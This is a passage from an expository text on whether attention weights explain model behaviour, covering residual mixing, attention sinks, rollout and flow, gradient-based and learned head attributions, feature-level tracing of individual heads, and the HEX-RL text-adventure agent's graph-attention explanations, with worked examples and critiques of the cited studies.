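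Recurrent models can meet the condition too. In Jain and Wallace's two-label classifiers, each hidden state affects the prediction only through a single score, so d is effectively 1. The 179 weights for an average IMDB review can therefore vary in at least 177 independent ways without changing the prediction.

Two heatmaps can look very different even when the rest of the network receives exactly the same values. The original weights are still an accurate record of the calculation.

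### Information that bypasses attention

A transformer's residual connection carries a position's incoming vector xᵢ past the attention step. With each item's contribution written out, the new vector is

x̃ᵢ = LayerNorm(xᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼf(xⱼ))

with the sum also taken over the heads. If xᵢ is much larger than the sum, even a weight of 0.67 may have little effect on the result.

To measure this effect, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split the new vector into what came from other positions and what came from the position itself. They then computed

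mixing ratio = ‖from other positions‖ / (‖from other positions‖ + ‖from the position itself‖)

The table gives the average ratio on Wikipedia text as more of the calculation is included.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Value vectors as well | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Residual connection as well | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Layer normalisation as well | 18.8% | 16.2% |

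When the whole calculation is included, less than a fifth of a position's new vector comes from other positions, although the attention weights alone would suggest that almost all of it does. Attention rollout assumes that attention and the residual connection count equally, which would give 48.6% for BERT-base.

These low ratios can be consistent with Brunner and colleagues' finding of strong mixing, because small changes accumulate across layers. If each of BERT's twelve layers kept 81.2% of a vector and the shares simply multiplied, about 8% of the original would remain at the end. The calculation is crude because vector lengths don't combine this simply and the analysis leaves out the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, but the result is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7%. A single layer's weights may therefore describe a small change to a vector even when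 attention across all the layers has a large effect.

The recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested had no residual connection around attention, so all the information from the text had to pass through the attention-weighted average. Some other recurrent models let information bypass this average. In Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, for example, the state that tracks the translation so far also helps to choose the next word.

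### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a lot of attention despite having little meaning or relevance to the task. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) treats the mismatch between a sink's large attention weight and its small contribution as its defining property. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average, but its average contribution weight was only 14.2%. They report identical figures for a LLaMA model with three billion parameters, so one set may be a mistake. For a one-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

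Researchers had seen the pattern in 2019 and called it "null attention" or a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it the "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after trying to save memory in long conversations. When they let Llama-2-13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the most recent 1,020 gave a perplexity of 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little.

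The model needs the sink because its weight affects the contributions of all the other tokens. If the sink has weight α₀ and a value close to zero, the head's output is approximately

(1 − α₀) × (p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ)

where the p's are the other tokens' weights, rescaled to sum to one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this formula and describes 1 − α₀ as a gate. With 90% of the weight on the sink, the head's output is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If one deletes the sink, the softmax spreads its weight over the other tokens and the output becomes ten times larger. A model that has never received such large outputs in training could easily fail, as Llama-2-13B did.

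A large weight on a sink therefore means that the head is adding little, not that the first word was important. The weight still strongly influences the output, even though the sink itself contributes almost nothing.

Sinks can also make attention look more selective than it is. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the entropy of LLaMA-3.1-8B's attention weights, which is higher when the weights are more spread out. The entropy was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

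### Why models develop attention sinks

Xiao and colleagues attributed the large weights on the first token to the softmax. A head's weights must sum to one even when no token contains useful information, and the first token is a convenient place for the surplus because every later token can attend to it. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved a version of this claim for a simple task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears and zero at every other position.

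When a one-layer model should output zero, it has to put nearly all the weight on the first token, which contains no content. If it gave ordinary tokens substantial weight, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and the model then couldn't output their average when the trigger appeared. For deeper models, Ran-Milo proved only that a sink must appear in some layer at some position. The proof does not apply to ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, and models with ReLU attention learned the task without a sink.

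*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar head in a real model, Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. In the paper's example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

They argue that switching heads off in this way is useful because repeated averaging over many layers makes hidden states too similar. In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" altered other tokens' hidden states much more when the marker that normally starts a text was removed. They predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion.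 In small models they trained themselves, sinks were almost absent when the training texts were 128 tokens long and common when the texts were longer. The training experiment is the better evidence because the Llama models differ in more than size.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how a sink forms. A few early layers give certain tokens extremely large hidden states. Normalisation then turns these into nearly the same vector in every text, which gives the tokens nearly constant keys. A head can learn queries that match those keys, so it can put its weight on these tokens regardless of the text. This account is compatible with the explanations based on the softmax and on mixing, which concern why sinks are useful.

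Researchers disagree more about whether the sink's own value vector matters. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that it tends to point away from other tokens' value vectors, with a cosine of about −0.2, while those tend to point the same way as one another. When they shrank the sink's value vector towards zero but kept its key, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose steadily. They conclude that the sink actively cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended tokens.

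A slightly negative sink value could help bring the output to zero. Suppose the other tokens' average value is 1. If the sink's value is 0, the output reaches zero only with a sink weight of exactly 1, which a softmax never produces. If the sink's value is −0.1, a weight of about 0.91 is enough.

This result complicates their comparison of contribution weights with attention weights, because they excluded sinks from the main removal tests. When they included sinks, removing the most attended tokens made the models collapse at once. They take this as a sign that attention overrates sinks. But under the comprehensiveness test, a ranking scores better when removing its top items does more damage, so the collapse counts in favour of attention. Excluding sinks is reasonable if the aim is to find the words whose meaning mattered, but it leaves out tokens that the output clearly depended on.

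Sinks may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that sinks in models that process images and text encode global information that affects the output. Adding a dedicated sink doesn't always stop other tokens from acting as sinks. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), researchers gave a model a learnable sink, but the first token remained the main sink in several heads.

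Ran-Milo's result for a single layer means that sinks don't require a deep network, but evidence from trained language models suggests that depth and long texts make them much more common. A recurrent classifier with one attention step probably benefits less from a sink, because its final layer relies on evidence from the average to classify every text.

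## What attention can show about large language models

People who explain a prediction with attention weights usually want to know which inputs mattered most, and their intended user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. In 2020, Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone with that aim would use attention when other methods exist to score inputs. These include gradients, deletion and relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score back through the network layer by layer. Such methods typically cover the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step and applies to hidden states that may already combine information from several words.

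Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients. If gradients are good enough to serve as the standard, a developer could use them instead. Attention is hardly more convenient, since gradients take only one extra line of code and one backward pass through the network. They also cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods (their name for attribution methods) produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where attention weights first looked like explanations.

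They concede that saliency methods have faults too. Some give unreliable results, and scores for separate words can't fully explain a deep network. They also accept that attention might suit a different user with a different aim, and that its role inside a model is worth studying. Later work has pursued both ideas, by combining attention weights with other information and by examining individual heads.

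### Following attention through several layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace a transformer's attention back through its layers to the input words. Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an output position to a word, then adds up the paths. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that could flow between the output position and the word.

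Suppose a two-layer model reads "key" and "cabinets" and uses a third position, the classification token, to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In the first layer, all three positions attend only to "key". In the second, the classification token gives "cabinets" a weight of 0.8 and "key" 0.2. Based on the second layer's weights alone, the prediction appears to have come mostly from "cabinets".

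Both methods allow for the residual connection by assuming that each position keeps half of its old content. In the second layer, the classification token therefore takes 0.5 from itself, 0.4 from "cabinets" and 0.1 from "key". In the first layer, the classification token and "cabinets" each take half of their content from "key", while "key" stays as it was. The rollout score for "key" is

(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.55

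A path can carry no more than its narrowest link, so attention flow replaces each product with the smaller of the two numbers:

0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0

| Method | Classification token | "key" | "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the last layer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attention rollout | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Both methods now rank "key" first. The flow scores don't sum to one because the method computes each word's maximum separately. In deeper models, paths share links, so one can't just add up their flows and needs a maximum-flow algorithm. The computation this requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, says attention flow requires too much computation for large language models.

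Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer on this verb task, and it reached 96% accuracy. They compared the classification token's attention with gradients and with blank-out scores, which measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes when an "unknown" token replaces a word. The table gives the average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences.

| Compared with | Weights, first layer | Weights, last layer | Rollout, all layers | Flow, all layers |
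|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout and flow agree with blank-out much better than the last layer's weights do. But the first layer's weights do almost as well as rollout on both measures, probably because they apply to vectors that each still represent a single word. On DistilBERT, fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the correlations with gradients were very low, at 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

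Abnar and Zuidema tested models in which every position can attend to the whole text. Most large language models generate text from left to right, so more positions can attend to the first tokens than to later ones. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this imbalance will bias both methods towards the first tokens unless one corrects for it. Attention sinks probably make the bias worse.

*AtMan* adapted rollout to generative models and compared it with the paper's own method, which manipulates attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1 and AtMan's was 73.7. Rollout may have done badly partly because it was designed for classifiers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* interprets rollout more cautiously, as a description of how attention spreads information rather than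 how the hidden states change.

### Adding gradients and relevance

Rollout gives the same scores whichever label one wants to explain. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, rollout can't show which region supports "dog" and which supports "cat". It also can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed both problems by replacing each layer's attention matrix A with

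Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A × R)⁺

The gradient ∇A measures how the chosen label's score would respond to a small change in each attention weight. R is the relevance of each weight, an estimate of how much of the label's score passed through it. The method multiplies the two entry by entry, and the plus sign means it sets negative results to zero. I is the identity matrix, which again stands for the residual connection. Multiplying the new matrices from all layers gives the final scores, as in rollout.

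Relevance propagation starts with the label's score and divides it among the inputs of each step, keeping the total the same. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5, giving 3. Multiplying each factor by its gradient credits the weight and the value with 3 each, for a total of 6. Chefer and colleagues rescale the two shares, here to 1.5 each. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) also found that multiplying inputs by gradients fails to preserve the total in attention heads, so some heads count for too much or too little. It proposes another rule that does preserve it and reports better results.

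Chefer and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They masked pixels in order of their relevance scores and averaged the classifier's accuracy as they masked between 10% and 90% of the image. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are masked first and slowly when they are masked last.

| Method | Accuracy, most relevant removed first | Accuracy, least relevant removed first |
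|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 23.99% | 45.55% |
| Attention rollout | 20.05% | 53.1% |
| Gradient × relevance, last layer | 18.01% | 52.43% |
| Gradient × relevance, all layers | 17.03% | 54.16% |

Replacing the weights with gradient times relevance in the last layer alone lowers the first figure by about six points, and combining all the layers lowers it by only one more. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the added information about the label, as Chefer and colleagues also conclude. On film reviews, their scores matched the passages people had marked as reasons better than the other methods did, but this is evidence only of plausibility. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), Chefer and colleagues later extended the method to models that combine images and text.

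These results don't fully answer Bastings and Filippova. The improved scores depend on gradients from a backward pass, so the method is a saliency method with attention as one component. The results do show that attention weights can be useful when one knows how the output depends on them.

### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses deletions rather than gradients to learn how much each head's attention should count. When Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, answered a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the article, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

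The method, called AT2, can score words, sentences or longer passages. For a sentence s, the score is

score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θ_H a_H(s)

Here a₁(s) is the total weight that head 1 gives to the words in s, averaged over the words of the response, and θ₁ is that head's coefficient. The sum includes every head in every layer. Suppose two heads give sentence A weights of 0.1 and 0.8, and sentence B weights of 0.6 and 0.1. A simple average ranks A first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, B comes first, by 0.55 to 0.17.

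To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 training examples. In each run, they blocked attention to each input token with a 50% chance and measured the probability of the original response. They then converted these probabilities to log-odds and adjusted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the unblocked tokens correlated with them as closely as possible. Training requires about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model, but AT2 can then score new responses without blocking any more tokens.

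The researchers compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients and a method that fits a new linear model to each response using 32 to 256 deletions. One test measured how much the probability of the response fell without the five highest-scoring words or sentences. Another measured how well the scores predicted the effects of random deletions. The tests used 400 examples from each of six datasets. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini summarised news and answered questions from documents. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, they traced answers to that reasoning as well as to the documents.

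AT2 consistently outperformed gradients and averaged attention. It did about as well as the method that needs new deletions for every response, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. The deletion method needed at least 32 runs of the model to match AT2, which took less than half the time of a single run. The time AT2 saves makes up for the time spent training it after about 2,000 responses.

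On HotpotQA, where each question requires two passages from a larger set, the model also answered better when it received only the passages that AT2 scored highest. Choosing passages by averaged attention or by 32 deletions helped less.

This is a stronger reply to Bastings and Filippova, because AT2 is faster and more accurate than the gradient method in these tests. It also supports their doubts about raw attention, since the researchers needed deletions to find out which heads to trust. AT2 is trained and tested on the effects of deletions, so the results can't reveal faults in deletion as a measure of influence. AT2 also assumes that the effects of separate deletions add up, so its scores can't be accurate when two sentences contain the same evidence and the response would change only if both were deleted.

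*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention values to predict the effect of removing an image region. It takes these values only from examples that the model answered correctly, so its scores may be less reliable for mistakes, which are often what developers most want to explain.

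### Does moving attention change what a model does?

AT2 only needs attention weights to predict the effects of deletions, and they could do that without causing anything. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to test causation directly. They suspected that function words, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation, help carry context through a sentence, so they increased attention to these words to see whether models would make better use of earlier text.

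The intervention added a fixed amount δ to the score of each function word before the softmax, in every head and layer. At δ = 2, the average weight on function words five tokens back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are increases of 16% and 24%, but the starting weights were small, so the intervention moved a much smaller share of the total attention.

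| Model | Random seeds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at 10–30 tokens, worse by 0.3 at 40–90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behavior but does not drive it. Their experiment gives this only limited support. They confirmed the shift in attention at a distance of five tokens. They also report no effect at longer distances, but they did not confirm the shift there and acknowledge that attention sinks may have absorbed it. The models are small, and the LLaMA results rest on two seeds. The reported point changes in "degradation" are also hard to interpret, because Dangal and Shakya define the term as the fall in attention with distance but also use it for worse predictions.

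Dangal and Shakya also tested whether models whose attention falls more slowly with distance are better at finding facts. The models had to recall an invented name from earlier text and rank it above three other names. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 81.7% in OPT and 89.7% in LLaMA, so the model that kept more of its attention did better, although Dangal and Shakya describe the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Both models also became more accurate as the distance grew, even though attention fell, which supports their case better. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

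In another experiment, they inserted commas at clause boundaries. At 80 tokens, this lowered GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, compared with 0.029 when they inserted random words at random positions. They infer that function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. But later positions can use a comma's hidden state only by attending to it, so the two are not as separate as they suggest. The results are compatible with the weaker conclusion that giving a token more weight doesn't help if its vector contains nothing more to use.

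Changing every head at once is also a crude test, because extra attention to commas might help one head and disrupt another, and the total effect would hide both.

### What an individual head does

Claims about a single head are easier to test. One such claim is that a head performs induction, meaning that it finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. This claim covers where the head attends, which depends on queries and keys, and what it copies from there, which depends on values. Researchers can test each part by changing it and observing the result.

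*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to do this and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers' earlier work had traced outputs through features, which are patterns in a hidden state that respond to recognisable content, such as the name of an aunt. The resulting diagrams, called attribution graphs, show how strongly each feature affects later ones. To make these effects simple to add up, the researchers held the attention weights fixed at their values for the text being analysed.

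Holding the attention fixed leaves out why the model attended where it did. For example, the model read "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continued with "Sally". The graph showed only that this "Sally" came from the earlier one. It didn't show why the heads attended to that word instead of another, which is what needs explaining.

The new method splits the score between a query position and a key position into contributions from pairs of features:

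score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (uᵢᵀWwⱼ) + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the query position and bⱼ the strength of feature j at the key position. The vectors uᵢ and wⱼ are the features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The remaining terms cover constant biases and whatever the features don't capture. If two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head carries from one feature to another, to tell which heads' scores are worth explaining.

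For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads and suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only when calculating those heads' scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts. When they also kept the other heads' attention fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that other heads normally take over when one stops attending. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also found redundant paths when it traced how attention heads in GPT-2 identify which of two people is receiving something.

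Another case shows why it matters which head is attending. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set that does so when they don't. When they replaced the "yellow" feature with "red" in the input to these heads' queries, attention moved from the first set to the second and the answer changed to "No". Changing a single head's output could also reverse the answer. A heatmap that averaged the heads might highlight "banana" in both cases, although the two sets of heads support opposite answers.

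This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers predicted the effect of a specific change and then made it. But their method explains one position's score, and an attention weight also depends on the other positions' scores. They can inspect those scores by hand but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model attended to features marking 1945 as the correct answer, but the researchers couldn't fully trace how it had recognised the answer. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* addresses the same problem by splitting queries and keys into a few components that people can interpret.

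In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads from the same model across a broad range of text and found that a head's behaviour rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. One head, which earlier work had found helps to measure the width of a line of text, also connects the parts of long words and the parts of years, such as "1" and "776". It responds strongly to years only from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed. The head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions appears to do the more general job of copying whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions.

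Even when researchers know part of what a head does, the word it attends to can be misleading. Luger and colleagues found a head that picks out mismatched places. They wrote 185 sentences, each listing four cities from one country and one foreign city. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

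## How a game-playing agent uses hierarchical graph attention to explain its actions

A person learns nothing useful from a head that attends to an unrelated "a". Attention over a knowledge graph should be easier to interpret, because the graph's items come from facts written in words. Peng and colleagues used this idea in HEX-RL (Hierarchically Explainable Reinforcement Learning), the agent that explained taking the jewelled egg.

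### Learning to play a text adventure

In a text adventure, the game describes a place in a few sentences and the player types a command such as "go north" or "open window". The game then describes the result. It never shows the whole world at once, so the player has to remember where things are and what they are for.

HEX-RL builds its commands from templates such as "take _" and "put _ on _", and fills the blanks with words from the game's vocabulary. A typical game has a vocabulary of 700 words and about 200 templates with up to two blanks each, which gives about 98 million possible commands. Choosing any four words from the same vocabulary would give about 240 billion.

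The agent's policy determines how likely it is to choose each command in a given state. HEX-RL learns its policy by reinforcement learning, which means that it plays many times and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. The reward is mainly the points that the game awards. Peng and colleagues use a method called Advantage Actor-Critic, in which an actor chooses commands and a critic predicts how much reward will follow from a state. After each command, the method compares the outcome with the critic's prediction:

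advantage = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward, V is the critic's prediction and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the critic predicted 4 points from the current state, the command earns 5, and the critic predicts 2 more from the next state. With HEX-RL's discount of 0.9, the advantage is 5 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = 2.8. Because the advantage is positive, training makes the command more likely in that state.

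### What the agent believes about the game

At each step, HEX-RL uses ALBERT, a language model, to answer questions about the game's text, such as "Where am I located?", "What is here?" and "What do I have?" Peng and colleagues trained ALBERT for this task on JerichoQA, a set of questions and answers about text games. The answers become nodes in the knowledge graph, and the questions determine the relations between them. If the answer to "What do I have?" is "egg", the agent records (player, has, egg). It then merges the new facts with the graph from the previous step.

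The agent also sorts the facts from the current step into four sub-graphs:

- attributes of objects, such as (egg, is, interactable)
- objects the player has, such as (player, has, knife)
- objects in the room, such as (trees, in, forest)
- locations and other information, such as (forest, north, house).

The full graph covers everything since the start of the game, but the agent takes its explanations from the sub-graphs. The agent therefore can't cite a fact it learned earlier unless the current text still supports it.

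The graph records the agent's beliefs, which may be false. In one published example from *zork1*, a bottle is on the kitchen table. The agent enters the command "open bottle" and gives "I have bottle" as part of its reason. This seems to be a mistake in extracting the facts, although Peng and colleagues present the example as a good explanation. They name extraction errors as one of two main causes of bad explanations. The other is that the graph may not store the kind of fact that was the real reason. For instance, when the agent went west from a room in the game *library*, the only reason it could give was "I am in the Rare Books now".

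### Turning a graph into vectors

HEX-RL encodes its graphs with graph attention networks, which Veličković and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each node starts with a vector, and the network updates it with an attention-weighted average over the node's neighbours and the node itself. For node i and neighbour j, with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, the score is

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

The matrix W and the vector a hold learned numbers, and ‖ joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. A softmax over the neighbours turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ, and the node's new vector is

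hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Whⱼ)

where σ is a non-linear function.

Suppose the graph links "egg" to "treasure" and "openable", and the weights are 0.5 on the egg itself, 0.3 on "treasure" and 0.2 on "openable". Half of the average then comes from the two neighbours. A second update would also bring in information from the neighbours' neighbours. The vector for "egg" therefore mixes information about the egg with information from the nodes around it, just as a hidden state mixes information from several words.

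This formula contains no term for the relation, so (egg, in, nest) and (egg, under, nest) would have the same effect. Sorting the facts into sub-graphs restores some of this information, because the network can then distinguish an object the player holds from one in the room.

### From the text and the graph to a command

HEX-RL adapts its attention mechanism from SHA-KG, an agent that Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) presented in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stacked Hierarchical Attention for Text-based Games*. The mechanism has two levels. The first combines the full graph with the text to produce a query, and the second uses the query to attend to the sub-graphs.

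The text has four parts: the description of the room, the game's response to the last command, the list of what the player is carrying, and the last command itself. A recurrent network encodes these as vectors o₁ to o₄, using its memory from the previous step. A graph attention network and a further layer reduce the full graph to one vector, g. The first level then computes

hᵢ = tanh(Wₒoᵢ + W_g g + b_g)

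αᵢ = softmax(W₁hᵢ + b₁)

q = g + α₁⊙o₁ + α₂⊙o₂ + α₃⊙o₃ + α₄⊙o₄

The W's and b's are learned parameters, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Peng and colleagues call ⊙ a dot product, but q has to be a vector, and a dot product gives a single number.

The second level repeats the calculation with q as the query. Separate graph attention networks encode the sub-graphs as vectors s₁ to s₄, and a linear transformation first gives q the same length as these:

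kᵢ = tanh(Wₛsᵢ + W_q q + b_q)

βᵢ = softmax(W_H kᵢ + b_H)

v = q + β₁⊙s₁ + β₂⊙s₂ + β₃⊙s₃ + β₄⊙s₄

The result, v, is the state vector from which the agent chooses its command.

Each βᵢ is a vector with a separate weight for every entry of sᵢ, whereas each item in the earlier attention steps had only one weight. Xu and colleagues designed SHA-KG this way to capture finer detail, and the equations for HEX-RL have the same form. Suppose there are only two sub-graphs, with the vectors (4, 0) for attributes and (0, 2) for the player's objects. If the weights on attributes are 0.75 for the first entry and 0.5 for the second, those on the player's objects are 0.25 and 0.5, and the weighted sum is (3, 1). SHA-KG has 50 weights for each sub-graph, so anyone who wants a single figure for a sub-graph must choose a way to combine them.

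The second level also adds q directly to the result, as a residual connection would. Since q contains information from the text and the full graph, that information reaches the state vector even if the sub-graph weights don't reflect it.

Two recurrent networks then turn v into a command. One picks a template, and the other fills its blanks with objects already in the full knowledge graph, a restriction called a graph mask. The graph therefore also affects the action through the mask, without attention. The mask doesn't guarantee a sensible command. SHA-KG, which has the same restriction, followed "take egg" with "put egg in egg" in a published log of *zork1*.

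Peng and colleagues argue that the attention weights reflect what the agent must focus on to maximise reward, because the agent learned them in pursuit of reward. But the training objective also includes terms for predicting which templates and objects are valid in the current state, so the network may have learned some of the attention weights for that purpose instead.

### From attention weights to "egg is interactable"

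When the agent climbs the tree, the game describes the nest and the jewelled egg. ALBERT's answers yield (egg, is, interactable), which goes into the attributes sub-graph, and (tree, in, forest), which goes into the sub-graph for objects in the room. The agent forms its query from the full graph and the text, attends to the four sub-graphs and computes the state vector. It uses this vector to pick the template "take _" and fill the blank with "egg", which earns 5 points.

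To explain the command, the agent needs a score for each node. According to Peng and colleagues, each sub-graph has a table of attention values with one row per node. Adding up a row gives the node's score, and the facts attached to the highest-scoring nodes form the explanation. A template for each sub-graph then turns the facts into sentences:

| Kind of fact | Form of the sentence |
|---|---|
| Attribute of an object | the object, "is", then the attribute |
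| Something the player holds | "I have", then the name of the thing |
| Object in the room | the object, "is in", then the place |
| How two places connect | the first place, "is in the", the compass direction, "of", then the second place |

In the tree, the agent selects (egg, is, interactable), and the first template gives "egg is interactable".

Neither the equations nor the paper's appendices show where the table of node scores comes from. The equations reduce each sub-graph to a single vector before applying attention, so the weights have one row for each entry of that vector, not one for each node. The vectors may have one entry for each node, in which case the weights on the entries would also be node scores. But the number of nodes changes as the agent explores, while the learned matrices have a fixed size, so the network would need a fixed set of slots for nodes.

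The scores may instead come from inside the graph attention networks, in which case they would show how much each node affected its neighbours' vectors, not how much it contributed to the state vector. Peng and colleagues also rank nodes by the absolute value of their scores, which would make no difference if the scores were softmax weights, since those can't be negative. To find out what the highest score means, readers would have to work it out from the agent's published code.

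Even reliable node scores may not determine which fact to print. In Peng and colleagues' diagram of the agent, the egg is both "treasure" and "openable", so the highest score for "egg" would be consistent with printing either fact. The published record of the "take egg" state includes the text, two of the facts, the command and the explanation, but no attention weights, so readers can't check how far the chosen fact was ahead of the others.

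### What SHA-KG's attention looked like

Xu and colleagues did publish attention weights, and their log of *zork1* includes the same scene in the tree. They cited both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the dispute over attention, but still thought their own weights were useful for interpretation, because weights over whole sub-graphs and passages resemble attention over regions of an image more than attention over words. They believed that work on image tasks, especially on agents that play visual games, had already proved that kind of attention to be interpretable. In the meta-review for NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, the reviewers called attention values "questionable" and asked for a more thorough analysis of what the model was doing.

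Xu and colleagues scored each part of the text or each sub-graph by adding up its 25 largest weights and applying another softmax to the totals. This can greatly exaggerate small differences. Suppose the 25 largest weights average 0.5 for one part of the text and 0.4 for another. The totals are 12.5 and 10, and the softmax turns them into 92% and 8%. Applying the softmax to the averages instead would give 52% and 48%.

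The next table shows the results of different ways of combining the same weights when SHA-KG chose "take egg".

| Method | Room description | Inventory | Game's response | Last command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.258 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.231 |
| Average of all weights | 0.263 | 0.202 | 0.331 | 0.204 |
| Sum of the 10 largest | 0.422 | 0.002 | 0.574 | 0.003 |
| Sum of the 25 largest | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.939 | 0.000 |
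| Sum of all weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Depending on the method, the game's response received between about a quarter and all of the attention. The room description and the game's response had identical wording at this step, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from 0.061 and 0.939 that the agent had relied on different information. Xu and colleagues based their choice of method on plausibility, using the sum of the 25 largest because they found that it "can best interpret the processes".

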